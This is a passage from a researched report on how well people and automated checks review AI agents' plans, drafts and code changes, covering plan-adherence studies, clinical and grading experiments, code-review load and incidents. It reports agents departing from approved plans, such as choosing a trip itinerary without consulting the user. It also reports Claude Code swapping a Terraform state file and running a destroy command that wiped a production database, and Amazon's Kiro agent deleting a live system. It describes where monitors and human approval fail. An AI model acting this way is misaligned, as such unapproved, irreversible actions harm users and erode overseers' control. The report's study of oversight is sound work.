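An agent can still fail even if a reviewer catches every error in its plan. He and colleagues examined 717 runs in which the agent started from a plan with the top rating, and 235 of them still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail of it wrong. In nearly all the others, it did not produce an action that the software could carry out.

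Most of the failures came from the trip to Japan, so the failure rate of one-third is not a good general estimate. In the two groups that could not edit plans, the reported percentages imply that the trip accounted for about 108 of 125 failures. The alarm and flight plans were also perfect but failed in only about 7% of runs.

The trip example shows that an agent can depart from an approved plan. The plan included a step asking the user to choose an itinerary, so someone who approved it would have expected to be consulted. When the agent ran automatically, it chose an itinerary itself, usually one that conflicted with the request.

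The share of correct trips rose from 3–6% to 22–23% when participants could check and correct each action before the agent took it. Most trips were still wrong, and He and colleagues note that not everyone noticed the conflicting itinerary. Approving every step also means handling more requests, which may make people read each one less carefully.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (September 2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how closely agents keep to their plans. The study involved no human reviewers. The agents first wrote a plan and then worked by a generic method called ReAct, in which the model chooses one action, receives the result and chooses the next. The plan stayed in the model's instructions, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out all the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions between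 them.

Oota and colleagues report in their abstract that agents kept the plan's structure in only 22–45% of runs on three sets of test tasks. Their detailed results range more widely, from 12% for one model on software repairs to 68% for another on one set of web-browsing tasks. Agents were much less likely to keep to longer plans. On those browsing tasks, one model kept to 59% of its plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with more than ten. The order for Pump A1, with nine or ten steps, would count as fairly long.

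An agent may have good reason to depart from a plan. It may skip a step that turns out to be unnecessary, just as a crew may fetch a second mechanic when the work order lists only one. The checking program could also miss a step that the agent carried out in an unexpected way. These percentages therefore don't show how often the agents did something a reviewer would have refused to approve, but they do show that a reviewer who has read the plan cannot assume the agent will follow it.

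One remedy is to have the software enforce the plan's structure. Oota and colleagues did this and raised the success rate on simulated household tasks from 48% to 92%, and on software repairs from 36% to 44%. But enforcing the structure does not guarantee that the agent follows the exact plan a person approved. In one of their designs, the agent rewrites the remaining steps after seeing the result of each one. In another, it carries out several competing plans and keeps the best result. A user who had approved only the first plan would not have reviewed the others.

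In radiotherapy, therapists confirm that the machine has received the approved plan. An agent could similarly stop and ask for approval again whenever its next action did not match an approved step, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Who took part, and which models they reviewed

Participants in the study by He and colleagues had little to lose. They earned £8.10 an hour, plus five pence for each good plan and each correct result, and the bank accounts were fictional. A person moving their own savings might read more carefully. But participants also had only six plans to review and no backlog, and they knew that researchers were studying them. The researchers excluded 99 of the 347 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, so those who remained were probably more attentive than the average recruit.

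None of the three experiments with people tested specialists on plans from their own field. A mechanic would probably notice a misplaced alignment check that an office worker would miss. Such expertise might help less with a flaw like the one in the currency plan, because finding it required knowledge of the agent's software rather than currency trading.

The models are also old. A newer agent that can take several actions per step would not have failed on the currency plan. Oota and colleagues used models from 2026, but nobody reviewed their plans. Newer models probably write fewer faulty plans, but the remaining errors could be harder to find, so the 13% detection rate could be too low or too high for plans written today.

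## Doctors, teachers and analysts who check machine drafts

Most of the people who reviewed agents' plans online had no special knowledge of the work those plans described. Doctors and teachers know their own fields, so they should be better able to catch errors in a draft. In the studies below, doctors checked replies to patients, teachers checked grades, and recruiters checked hiring recommendations. Online workers also checked figures taken from company reports, work an analyst might otherwise do. These studies measured over-reliance on a machine's draft or judgement. None tested work orders, so applying the results to a planner who reviews the order for Pump A1 is an inference.

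### Replies to patients

Many patients can now message their doctor through a website, and software drafts a reply for the doctor to edit and send. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 messages with drafted replies, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the replies contained either factual mistakes or omissions that could harm the patient.

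Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. That second range probably describes the four drafts individually. If so, 25% to 35% of the doctors caught each error, and no more than five caught every error, since at least one error got past 15 of them.

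Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, so these figures imply that another four to eight edited it but left the error in. A clinic that took edits as a sign of careful review would be wrong about those doctors. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

In practice, clinicians leave most drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of drafts overall. This is only weak evidence that clinicians reject bad drafts, because the software drafted a reply to every message and 80% of messages never received a reply. An unused draft may have been bad, or the message may have needed no answer.

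### A wrong grade from a colleague or an algorithm

All the faulty replies in the doctors' study came from AI, so the study can't show whether the doctors would have caught more errors in a colleague's draft. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made that comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly chose which teachers to tell that a colleague had given the grade and which to tell that an algorithm had.

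The exercise had five parts, and a list showed which ones the student had got right. In one version, the student got four parts right, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. In the other, the student got only one part right, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade in either direction.

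| Proposed grade of 5 | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "algorithm" | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (*p* = 0.003) |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (*p* = 0.69) |

The study's main finding is that the distance was 22% larger when teachers thought a harsh grade came from an algorithm. That percentage is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by the 1.38 points that remained when teachers thought a colleague had given the grade. It does not measure how many teachers corrected the grade. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. The rest of the effect appears after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics.

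The label also explains only a small part of the teachers' error. The proposed grade was three points harsher than the fair one. On average, teachers corrected about 54% of that gap when they thought a colleague had proposed the grade and 47% when they thought an algorithm had, so they left about half of an obvious error in place in both cases. Some of the remaining gap may be ordinary disagreement about how to grade, because no group graded the same work without a proposed grade.

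Goulas and colleagues deliberately made the fair grade easy to work out from the list of right and wrong answers, so the experiment measured the teachers' willingness to overrule a grade more than their ability to find an error. Few reviewers of plans have such a list, but they may also hesitate to overrule a draft. A mechanic who suspects that the alignment check is in the wrong place in a work order still has to decide whether to send the order back.

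In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains why the label would matter only for harsh grades: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The paper's evidence for this is confusing. It attributes much of the effect to teachers rating the algorithm's ability higher than the colleague's, but also reports that they rated the algorithm's ability lower for both harsh and lenient grades. The teachers gave these ratings after entering their own grades, and as Silicon Canals points out, a teacher who has just let a grade stand has a reason to rate the grader well.

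The result for lenient grades is also uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41 points) includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. But Goulas and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two effects when they analysed all the teachers together.

The researchers found no sign that labelling a draft as AI-generated made reviewers read it more carefully, as a company might hope. If the pattern carried over to maintenance, reviewers would be slower to remove an unnecessary permit from an AI-labelled order than from a colleague's, and about equally likely to notice a missing one. The harm would then be mostly wasted time, but nobody has tested this.

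### First impressions

People might also judge a machine by its first few answers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers in the United States. The workers looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it for a given year and category of emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the workers said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors.

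Half of the workers started with three correct figures, and the other half started with three wrong ones. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of which were wrong. The early figures made no meaningful difference to how many later errors people caught or how many correct figures they wrongly flagged.

In the flight-planning experiment, pilots saw two good suggestions before the poor one, which may have made them more trusting. Beck and colleagues' result makes that explanation somewhat less likely. But their workers spent only about three and a half minutes on the first three tables, whereas a planner may see good drafts for months before a dangerous one. Trust built up over months could have a much larger effect than a first impression.

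### When objecting takes more work than approving

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to correct the AI. Half of the workers only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to type in the right ones. Those who had to type corrections flagged fewer figures and missed more errors.

People who had to supply the right figure also flagged fewer correct figures as wrong, a benefit that the paper's abstract leaves out. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, although the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. In the terms used for work orders, the requirement lowered the detection rate and raised the specificity. Perhaps some people looked for a better figure, found none and realised that the AI had been right.

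Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each mistake can do. A false alarm about a work order may take a planner ten minutes to clear up, but a missed isolation step can kill someone. Software that lets a planner approve an order with one click, but requires a reason and a replacement part number to reject it, would probably lead planners to approve more faulty orders. Beck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one group flag errors and another correct them. At a plant, the planner could flag the seal as doubtful and the storeroom staff could find the right one.

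A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of workers had no meaningful effect either. The workers may already have been trying hard, or the bonus may have been too small and too unlikely to matter.

The type of error made a much larger difference. Workers caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke a rule for what counts as a valid emissions figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The missing hot-work permit for Pump A1 is an error of this kind. In one table, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can calculate emissions from electricity in two ways. Only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

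Workers did not slow down when a figure was wrong. They spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong figures and 55 seconds on tables with correct ones.

### Sceptical reviewers

About 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. Those with more negative attitudes missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. The version of *Bias in the Loop* in *Harvard Data Science Review* calls attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The task could not have influenced these answers, as it could have influenced the teachers' ratings. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have done better for some other reason.

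The sceptics also flagged more correct figures, but the task limited how much this could lower their scores. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so a person who flagged everything would have scored 57%, not far below the actual average. Most real drafts contain far fewer errors, and people tend to miss errors more often when they are rare.

Which reviewer is more accurate can depend on how common errors are. In an invented example, a sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly flags 35% of correct figures, while a trusting reviewer catches 65% and wrongly flags 25%. With four errors in seven figures, the sceptic is right 71% of the time and the trusting reviewer 69%. With one error in 20, the sceptic is right 65.5% of the time and the trusting reviewer 74.5%. The sceptic still misses fewer errors, so a plant manager might prefer the sceptic for dangerous jobs but find the extra false alarms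 frustrating on routine ones.

The results from the study of teachers may be similar. The AI label had a statistically significant effect on harsh grades among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology, but not among older, less educated or less technologically confident teachers. Goulas and colleagues caution that some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap, so the groups may not really differ. Still, neither study gives managers much reason to put the most enthusiastic AI users in charge of checking its output.

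### Does better AI make reviewers try less?

Dell'Acqua argued in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) that a more accurate machine can lead to worse decisions because the person checking it stops trying. His mathematical model concerns a recruiter who must decide whether a candidate is good enough to hire. The recruiter scores 1 point for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The recruiter can follow the machine's advice and lose no points, or find out the right answer for certain and lose *C* points, where *C* is less than ½. A recruiter who wants the highest expected score will investigate only if the chance that the machine's advice is wrong is greater than *C*.

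Suppose *C* is 0.10, so the recruiter investigates only when following the machine's advice carries more than a 10% risk of error. If a mediocre machine leaves the recruiter 85% sure about a candidate, the risk is 15%, so the recruiter investigates and always decides correctly. If a better machine leaves the recruiter 92% sure, the risk is 8%, so the recruiter follows the advice. Accuracy falls from 100% to 92% because the machine improved. In the model, decisions are perfect if the machine is useless, since the recruiter then always investigates, or if it never errs, but they can be worse in between.

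The recruiter in this example is arguably behaving sensibly. After subtracting the effort of investigating, the recruiter gains 0.90 with the mediocre machine and 0.92 with the better one. An employer who paid for the recruiter's time and suffered the same loss from a wrong decision would also gain from the better machine. Lower effort becomes a problem when someone else bears most of the harm. For example, a planner who approves a faulty isolation step saves a few minutes, but the mechanic who opens the pump gets hurt.

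Dell'Acqua tested his prediction with 181 professional recruiters. He paid them an average of about $40 an hour, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whether each candidate's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

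Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. All the recruiters practised on 12 applications and learned whether each decision was right, then reviewed the 32 applications that counted. They had to click to reveal each part of an application, so he could measure their effort by their clicks as well as their time.

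Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent less time and effort on each application than those whose AI was 75% accurate, followed its advice more readily and made less accurate assessments. Those with the 75% accurate AI also improved with practice. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of these differences. Their habit of thinking for themselves helped them do well with the weaker AI but hurt their performance when the AI was always right.

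### What the recruiters' accuracy shows

The accuracy figures are rather different from what a reader would expect from the title of Dell'Acqua's paper. Collins (2024) calculated them in *Human-AI collaboration* from the regression results, assuming that Dell'Acqua had used a linear model.

| Help from AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 72.3% |
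| Weaker AI | About 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | About 85% | 74.4% |

The recruiters with the better AI were only one percentage point less accurate than those with the weaker one. Collins says the difference was clearer on a second measure, which also counted the recruiters' confidence in each decision, but that it only just reached statistical significance. He doubts it would appear again in a new study. Besides giving different percentages, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes, and this wording may have affected how hard people tried.

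The larger gap is between the recruiters with the better AI, who were right 74.4% of the time, and the AI itself, which was right about 85% of the time. To do that much worse, they must have overruled it in at least one case in ten, mostly when it was right. Overruling 15% of its recommendations at random would have produced the same accuracy. These recruiters may have tried less hard than the others, but their main problem was relying on the AI too little, and trying even less would have made them more accurate.

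The earlier break-even calculation for work orders assumed that reviewers never damage a correct draft, but this result also shows that they sometimes do. If the recruiters had never overturned a correct recommendation, an AI error rate of 15% would have led to at most 15 wrong decisions per 100. They made about 26 after reviewing the AI's recommendations.

Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a person who makes an effort always finds the right answer, which makes lost effort look harmful. But the recruiters who worked without AI were right only 72.3% of the time. He acknowledges that perfect accuracy is a simplification and says the basic tension would remain without it. It would, but it matters much less if the extra effort barely improves accuracy.

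Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Unless radiologists can overcome such mistakes, the researchers consider it best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and only rarely to a person with AI help.

Collins goes further and would remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. The figures support that if the two kinds of mistake are about equally harmful. The recommendation is much harder to apply to work orders. The recruiters had to guess mathematical ability from an application, and they knew nothing about the candidates that the AI didn't. A planner may know things the software doesn't, such as that a valve no longer closes or that a new pipe blocks the hoist. Accepting the software's estimate of labour hours without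 much thought probably does little harm, but if the planner gives the isolation steps as little thought, the faulty valve could go unnoticed.

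## Software changes that arrive faster than people can review them

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study each had 44 applications to review and no backlog. Programmers who check one another's work do have a backlog, and it grows when their colleagues start using coding agents, which write and run software on request. The best data on this come from one company's records, which cover how much review took place but not the share of errors reviewers caught. The only measured detection rate is for single commands and comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent it tested.

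### Code changes and infrastructure plans

A programmer usually submits a change to shared software as a pull request, which shows the lines the change would add and remove. Automated tests run on it, and a colleague reads it, comments if necessary and approves it. Someone then merges it into the shared code. Unlike someone who approves a work order, the colleague who reviews a pull request can run the finished product.

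An infrastructure plan is more like a work order. Many companies rent servers, databases and networks from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Some manage them with Terraform, a utility that Tom's Hardware says can create or destroy entire setups. Terraform compares a written description of what should exist with its state file, a record of what it already manages. It then prints a plan that lists everything it would create, change or delete, and normally waits for a person to approve it. If the state file is missing or wrong, the plan will be wrong.

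### Twice the changes per developer

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. (Hao He is not the He who ran the online experiment on agents' plans.) The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

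Some of the increase followed trends that affected everyone at the company. After allowing for those trends, He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. They are more confident that AI use raised output than about how much, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

The company also had more developers by the end, so the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

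The table applies those shares to every 100 changes submitted in early 2025. The counts are approximate because they are based on the assumption that the higher shares describe that period.

| What people did with the change | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

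Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but approvals without comment nearly tripled, and the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but the approval is not evidence of a careful reading. Automated AI reviews filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% to 84% of changes.

AI-authored changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, even after He and colleagues adjusted for author, month and size. This elapsed time includes waiting, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent longer reading the changes. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes from all the agents it examined merged faster on average than those written by people. This may be because people give agents simpler tasks. In both studies,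 agents' changes mostly drew more comments than other changes.

Other organisations also do less human review of changes made with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review.

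### Why a flat revert rate proves little about missed errors

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. At the company with the mandate, reverts declined slightly as a share of all changes. The share of changes that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. This is a fair reading, because if weaker review had let through many serious and obvious failures, somebody would have had to revert them.

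Errors that nobody noticed would not appear in the revert rate at all. Even when someone notices an error, they may write a fix instead of undoing the change. With *b* as the error rate of the drafts, *d* as the detection rate and *r* as the share of escaped errors that someone reverts,

revert rate = *b* × (1 − *d*) × *r*

The rate can therefore stay the same while review gets much worse. Each row of this invented table describes 1,000 changes.

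| Situation | Faulty | Caught in review | Escaped | Reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 100 | 70 | 30 | 15 |
| Better drafts, weaker review | 50 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Same drafts, weaker review, fewer errors traced | 100 | 40 | 60 | 15 |

The last row is the worrying one, and it is plausible because people who have not read a change may take longer to trace a later fault to it.

If the share of changes that are reverted stays steady, the number of reverts rises as the number of changes grows. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all changes. They also looked for hidden repair work and found that developers were not disproportionately likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. That is reassuring about errors that surface within two weeks, but a security hole can go unnoticed for years,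 and He and colleagues say they cannot rule out harm to quality.

The merge rate is even harder to interpret because it is an acceptance rate, like the 96% for maintenance orders.

### A reviewer with time for 18 changes

Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day and needs 20 minutes for each change, which is enough time for 18 changes. If 36 arrive each day, the reviewer can either give each one ten minutes or review 18 properly and leave the other 18 waiting. If they do the latter, the backlog after a five-day week is 90 changes, which is another full week's work.

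Few companies would let the review queue grow indefinitely. They would more likely rush the reviews or skip some, and the better choice depends on how many more faults reviewers miss when they hurry. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, and a 20-minute review catches 60% of those while a 10-minute review catches 40%.

| Policy | Faulty changes that escape each day |
|---|---|
| 18 arrive, 20 minutes each | 0.7 |
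| 36 arrive, 10 minutes each | 2.2 |
| 36 arrive, 20 minutes for a random half, no review for the rest | 2.5 |

Hurrying through every change is slightly better here. It would be worse if a ten-minute review caught less than 30% of the errors, which is half the rate of a full review. That could easily happen if the reviewer needs the first ten minutes just to understand what the change is for.

The example also assumes that each review still takes 20 minutes, although the median change at the company grew from 35 lines to 61. If reading time grew in proportion, each review would take about 35 minutes, and the reviewer would finish only ten a day.

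### How an agent deleted a course platform

On the night of 26 February 2026, a coding agent deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. The deletion included a database with two and a half years of students' work. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club and took responsibility for the incident, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. His account covers only one incident, so it cannot show how common such incidents are.

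Grigorev wanted to move a different website to AWS. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, advised him to keep the new site separate, but he added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. He expected this to save $5 to $10 a month.

At about 10 p.m., Grigorev let the agent run Terraform's plan and then carry it out. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing servers as if they did not exist. He saw that Terraform was creating a long list of things, most of which he knew already existed. He asked the agent why there were so many, learned that Terraform had found nothing in place, and cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates.

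Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates through AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. The agent reported that it had identified them and was deleting them, which sounded right to him. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including the missing state file, to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev did not notice. The old file listed everything on the course platform.

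The agent then wrote that it could not finish the deletions that way and would use Terraform's destroy command, which removes every resource listed in the state file. It added that removing the resources through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler because Terraform had created them. Grigorev thought this was logical and did not stop the agent. He discovered the damage when he checked the platform and found it offline.

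Grigorev's account does not mention a list of what the command would delete. His timeline says the agent ran Terraform with automatic approval, a setting that skips the usual confirmation. He had therefore accepted the agent's reason for the command without reviewing a plan. He had spotted the problem with the first plan because a list conflicted with what he knew. A list of deletions would have included the course database, which he would very probably have recognised.

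Without the list, Grigorev could have noticed that the agent was replacing the state file only if he was watching closely and understood what would follow. The same destroy command was reasonable with one state file and disastrous with the other. The consequences of the order for Pump A1 changed in a similar way when the standby pump began to overheat after the reviewer had approved Tuesday's date. Lack of expertise is a poor explanation, since Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it.

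The command had deleted the automatic backups along with the database. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later. He now reads every plan himself, does not let agents run Terraform, and keeps backups outside Terraform's control. He also turned on deletion protection, so AWS will refuse to delete the database until someone removes the protection, even if a tired reviewer approves the command.

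### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported on a briefing note for engineers who run Amazon's shop, whose website and app had been down for nearly six hours that month. The note described a trend of incidents with a "high blast radius" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

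Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) presents this denial alongside CNBC's report on internal documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme in which engineers must get two reviews before deploying a change to any of 335 critical systems. Amazon may never have adopted the rule described in the note, or may have adopted it in another form, but the published accounts do not settle the matter.

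A sign-off rule like the reported one would still be limited by how many changes senior engineers can review. If six junior engineers each sent a senior colleague six AI-assisted changes a day, the senior engineer would have 36 to review and time for 18. Sign-off would also have helped with the wiki error only if the senior engineer happened to know that the page was out of date. Similarly, a reviewer of the order for Pump A1 would have had to know that the seal was outdated.

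The Financial Times reported that, in a different incident in December 2025, AWS's cost calculator failed for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent make changes and the agent deleted and recreated the system. Amazon blames misconfigured access rights, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or with a manual change. It acknowledges that it then required a colleague's review for access to live systems.

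### Hundreds of harmless requests

A coding agent may also ask its user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. When the agent presents a whole plan, users reject 39% of plans. This does not show that they find more errors in plans, because they may reject a plan after changing their minds. But they evidently don't approve plans routinely.

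Most requests are harmless, so even careful users would approve most of them. But careful reading rarely turns up a dangerous request. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes 15 seconds. The user would then spend more than four hours reading for every dangerous request they had a chance to stop. In Dell'Acqua's terms, the risk of error on any one request is far below the cost of investigating it. Because clicking "approve" is almost always right, it soon becomes a habit. Planners who approve maintenance orders in batches could easily develop the same habit.

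Anthropic gave a coding task to 1,053 paid testers who did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic check. The testers worked in a test environment, where none of their own code was at risk. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between people, if the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when their own code was at risk, they would still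 miss more than half.

### Smaller changes and better tests

One remedy is to ask programmers and agents for smaller changes. A reviewer can understand 30 lines more easily than 300, and a small change is easier to undo. But splitting a large change leaves just as many lines to read and requires more approvals, which may encourage reviewers to click "approve" out of habit. At the company with the mandate, the share of changes with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

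Automated tests can run on every change, however many arrive, and fatigue does not affect them. But they find only the faults that someone thought to test for. If the same agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, and the tests will pass.

Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), argues that passing tests create a further problem. Programmers who write a change by hand have to understand the existing code, or the change will probably fail. When an agent's change has already passed its tests, nothing checks whether the reviewer understands it, and people are poor judges of their own understanding. The argument is based on psychology rather than measurements of code review, but it does explain how a conscientious reviewer could approve a faulty change.

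### Review by a second model

Machine review has the most data behind it, though mainly for commands. Anthropic's automatic check uses a language model to judge each risky action before the agent takes it. In Anthropic's study, the check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%.

The check did less well on dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real work. It missed 17% of 52 such cases, though with a sample this small, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%. The test included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so it left out any that nobody noticed.

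Adding the human testers in Anthropic's study to the automated check would have barely improved it. Together, they would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, whereas at their usual rate of 13.6% they would have stopped about 16. Like the chain of radiotherapy checks, the testers and the automated check were not independent.

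The check receives the user's requests and the agent's next action, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the decision. Grigorev had let the destroy command run because the agent's explanation sounded logical. The check might still have allowed the command, because Grigorev had asked the agent to delete things. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

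It is less clear whether models are equally good at reviewing code. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined changes reviewed by GitHub's Copilot. People's changes merged slightly faster than the baseline, while bots' changes merged at a rate about 21% lower. Neither result measures how many errors Copilot found. A reviewing model may share the writing model's blind spots, particularly if both rely on the same outdated wiki.

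### Keeping people for the risky changes

The remaining option is to focus human review where an error would do the most harm. In the capacity example, suppose the company can sort the 36 daily changes by risk, and the riskier half contains 80% of the faulty ones. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of those 18 changes and skips the rest, about 1.9 faulty changes get through, compared with 2.2 if the reviewer hurries through all 36. Sorting helps only if the riskier half contains more than two-thirds of the faulty changes, or the more harmful ones.

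The company with the mandate eventually did something similar, sending many changes through AI review and automatic approval. Its slowest changes then got through faster overall, mainly because fewer waited for a person. Among changes that received written comments from a reviewer, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the increase. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

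It is hard to predict which changes are risky. Grigorev thought he was cleaning up a few duplicates, and a program that sorted tasks by their description might well have classified the task as low-risk. A rule based on the action itself is more dependable. Deleting a live database is hard to reverse, and rare enough that a person has time to read the full list of deletions every time. Anthropic still recommends that users review an agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

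## What happens to skill when the machine does the work

Reserving human review for the riskiest changes works only if the reviewers can still judge them. Someone who stops writing code or plans loses the practice that made them a good judge. Bainbridge had this worry about control rooms. Researchers have since tested parts of her argument on doctors, programmers and airline pilots by measuring how well they work without a machine after using one. None of these studies measured how well planners find errors in drafts, so applying their results to plan review is an inference.

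### Three ways to miss the same permit

Suppose a planner approves the order for Pump A1 without noticing that it lacks a hot-work permit. The planner may have known that heating a coupling requires one but forgotten after a year of approving drafts, which is called deskilling. A planner who joined after the software arrived may never have learned the rule. Or the planner may know the rule but not think of it while reading a finished draft, even though they would have added the permit when writing the order by hand.

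The remedy depends on the cause. Practice helps people who forget and training helps those who never learned, but neither does much for a planner who has the knowledge and doesn't use it. That planner probably needs a different kind of review, such as one where they list the permits the job requires.

Each cause also requires a different kind of study. To show that people lose a skill, researchers would test experienced workers without the machine, give it to a randomly chosen half for several months, and then test everyone again without it. To show that people fail to acquire a skill, they would teach beginners with or without the machine and test them all without it. To show that people have a skill but don't use it, they would ask the same planners to write one plan and review another, and check whether they overlook things in the review that they account for in their own plans. In Layton's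 flight-planning experiment, one pilot who had accepted the computer's poor route said afterwards that the other route was clearly preferable, which hints at this last pattern.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

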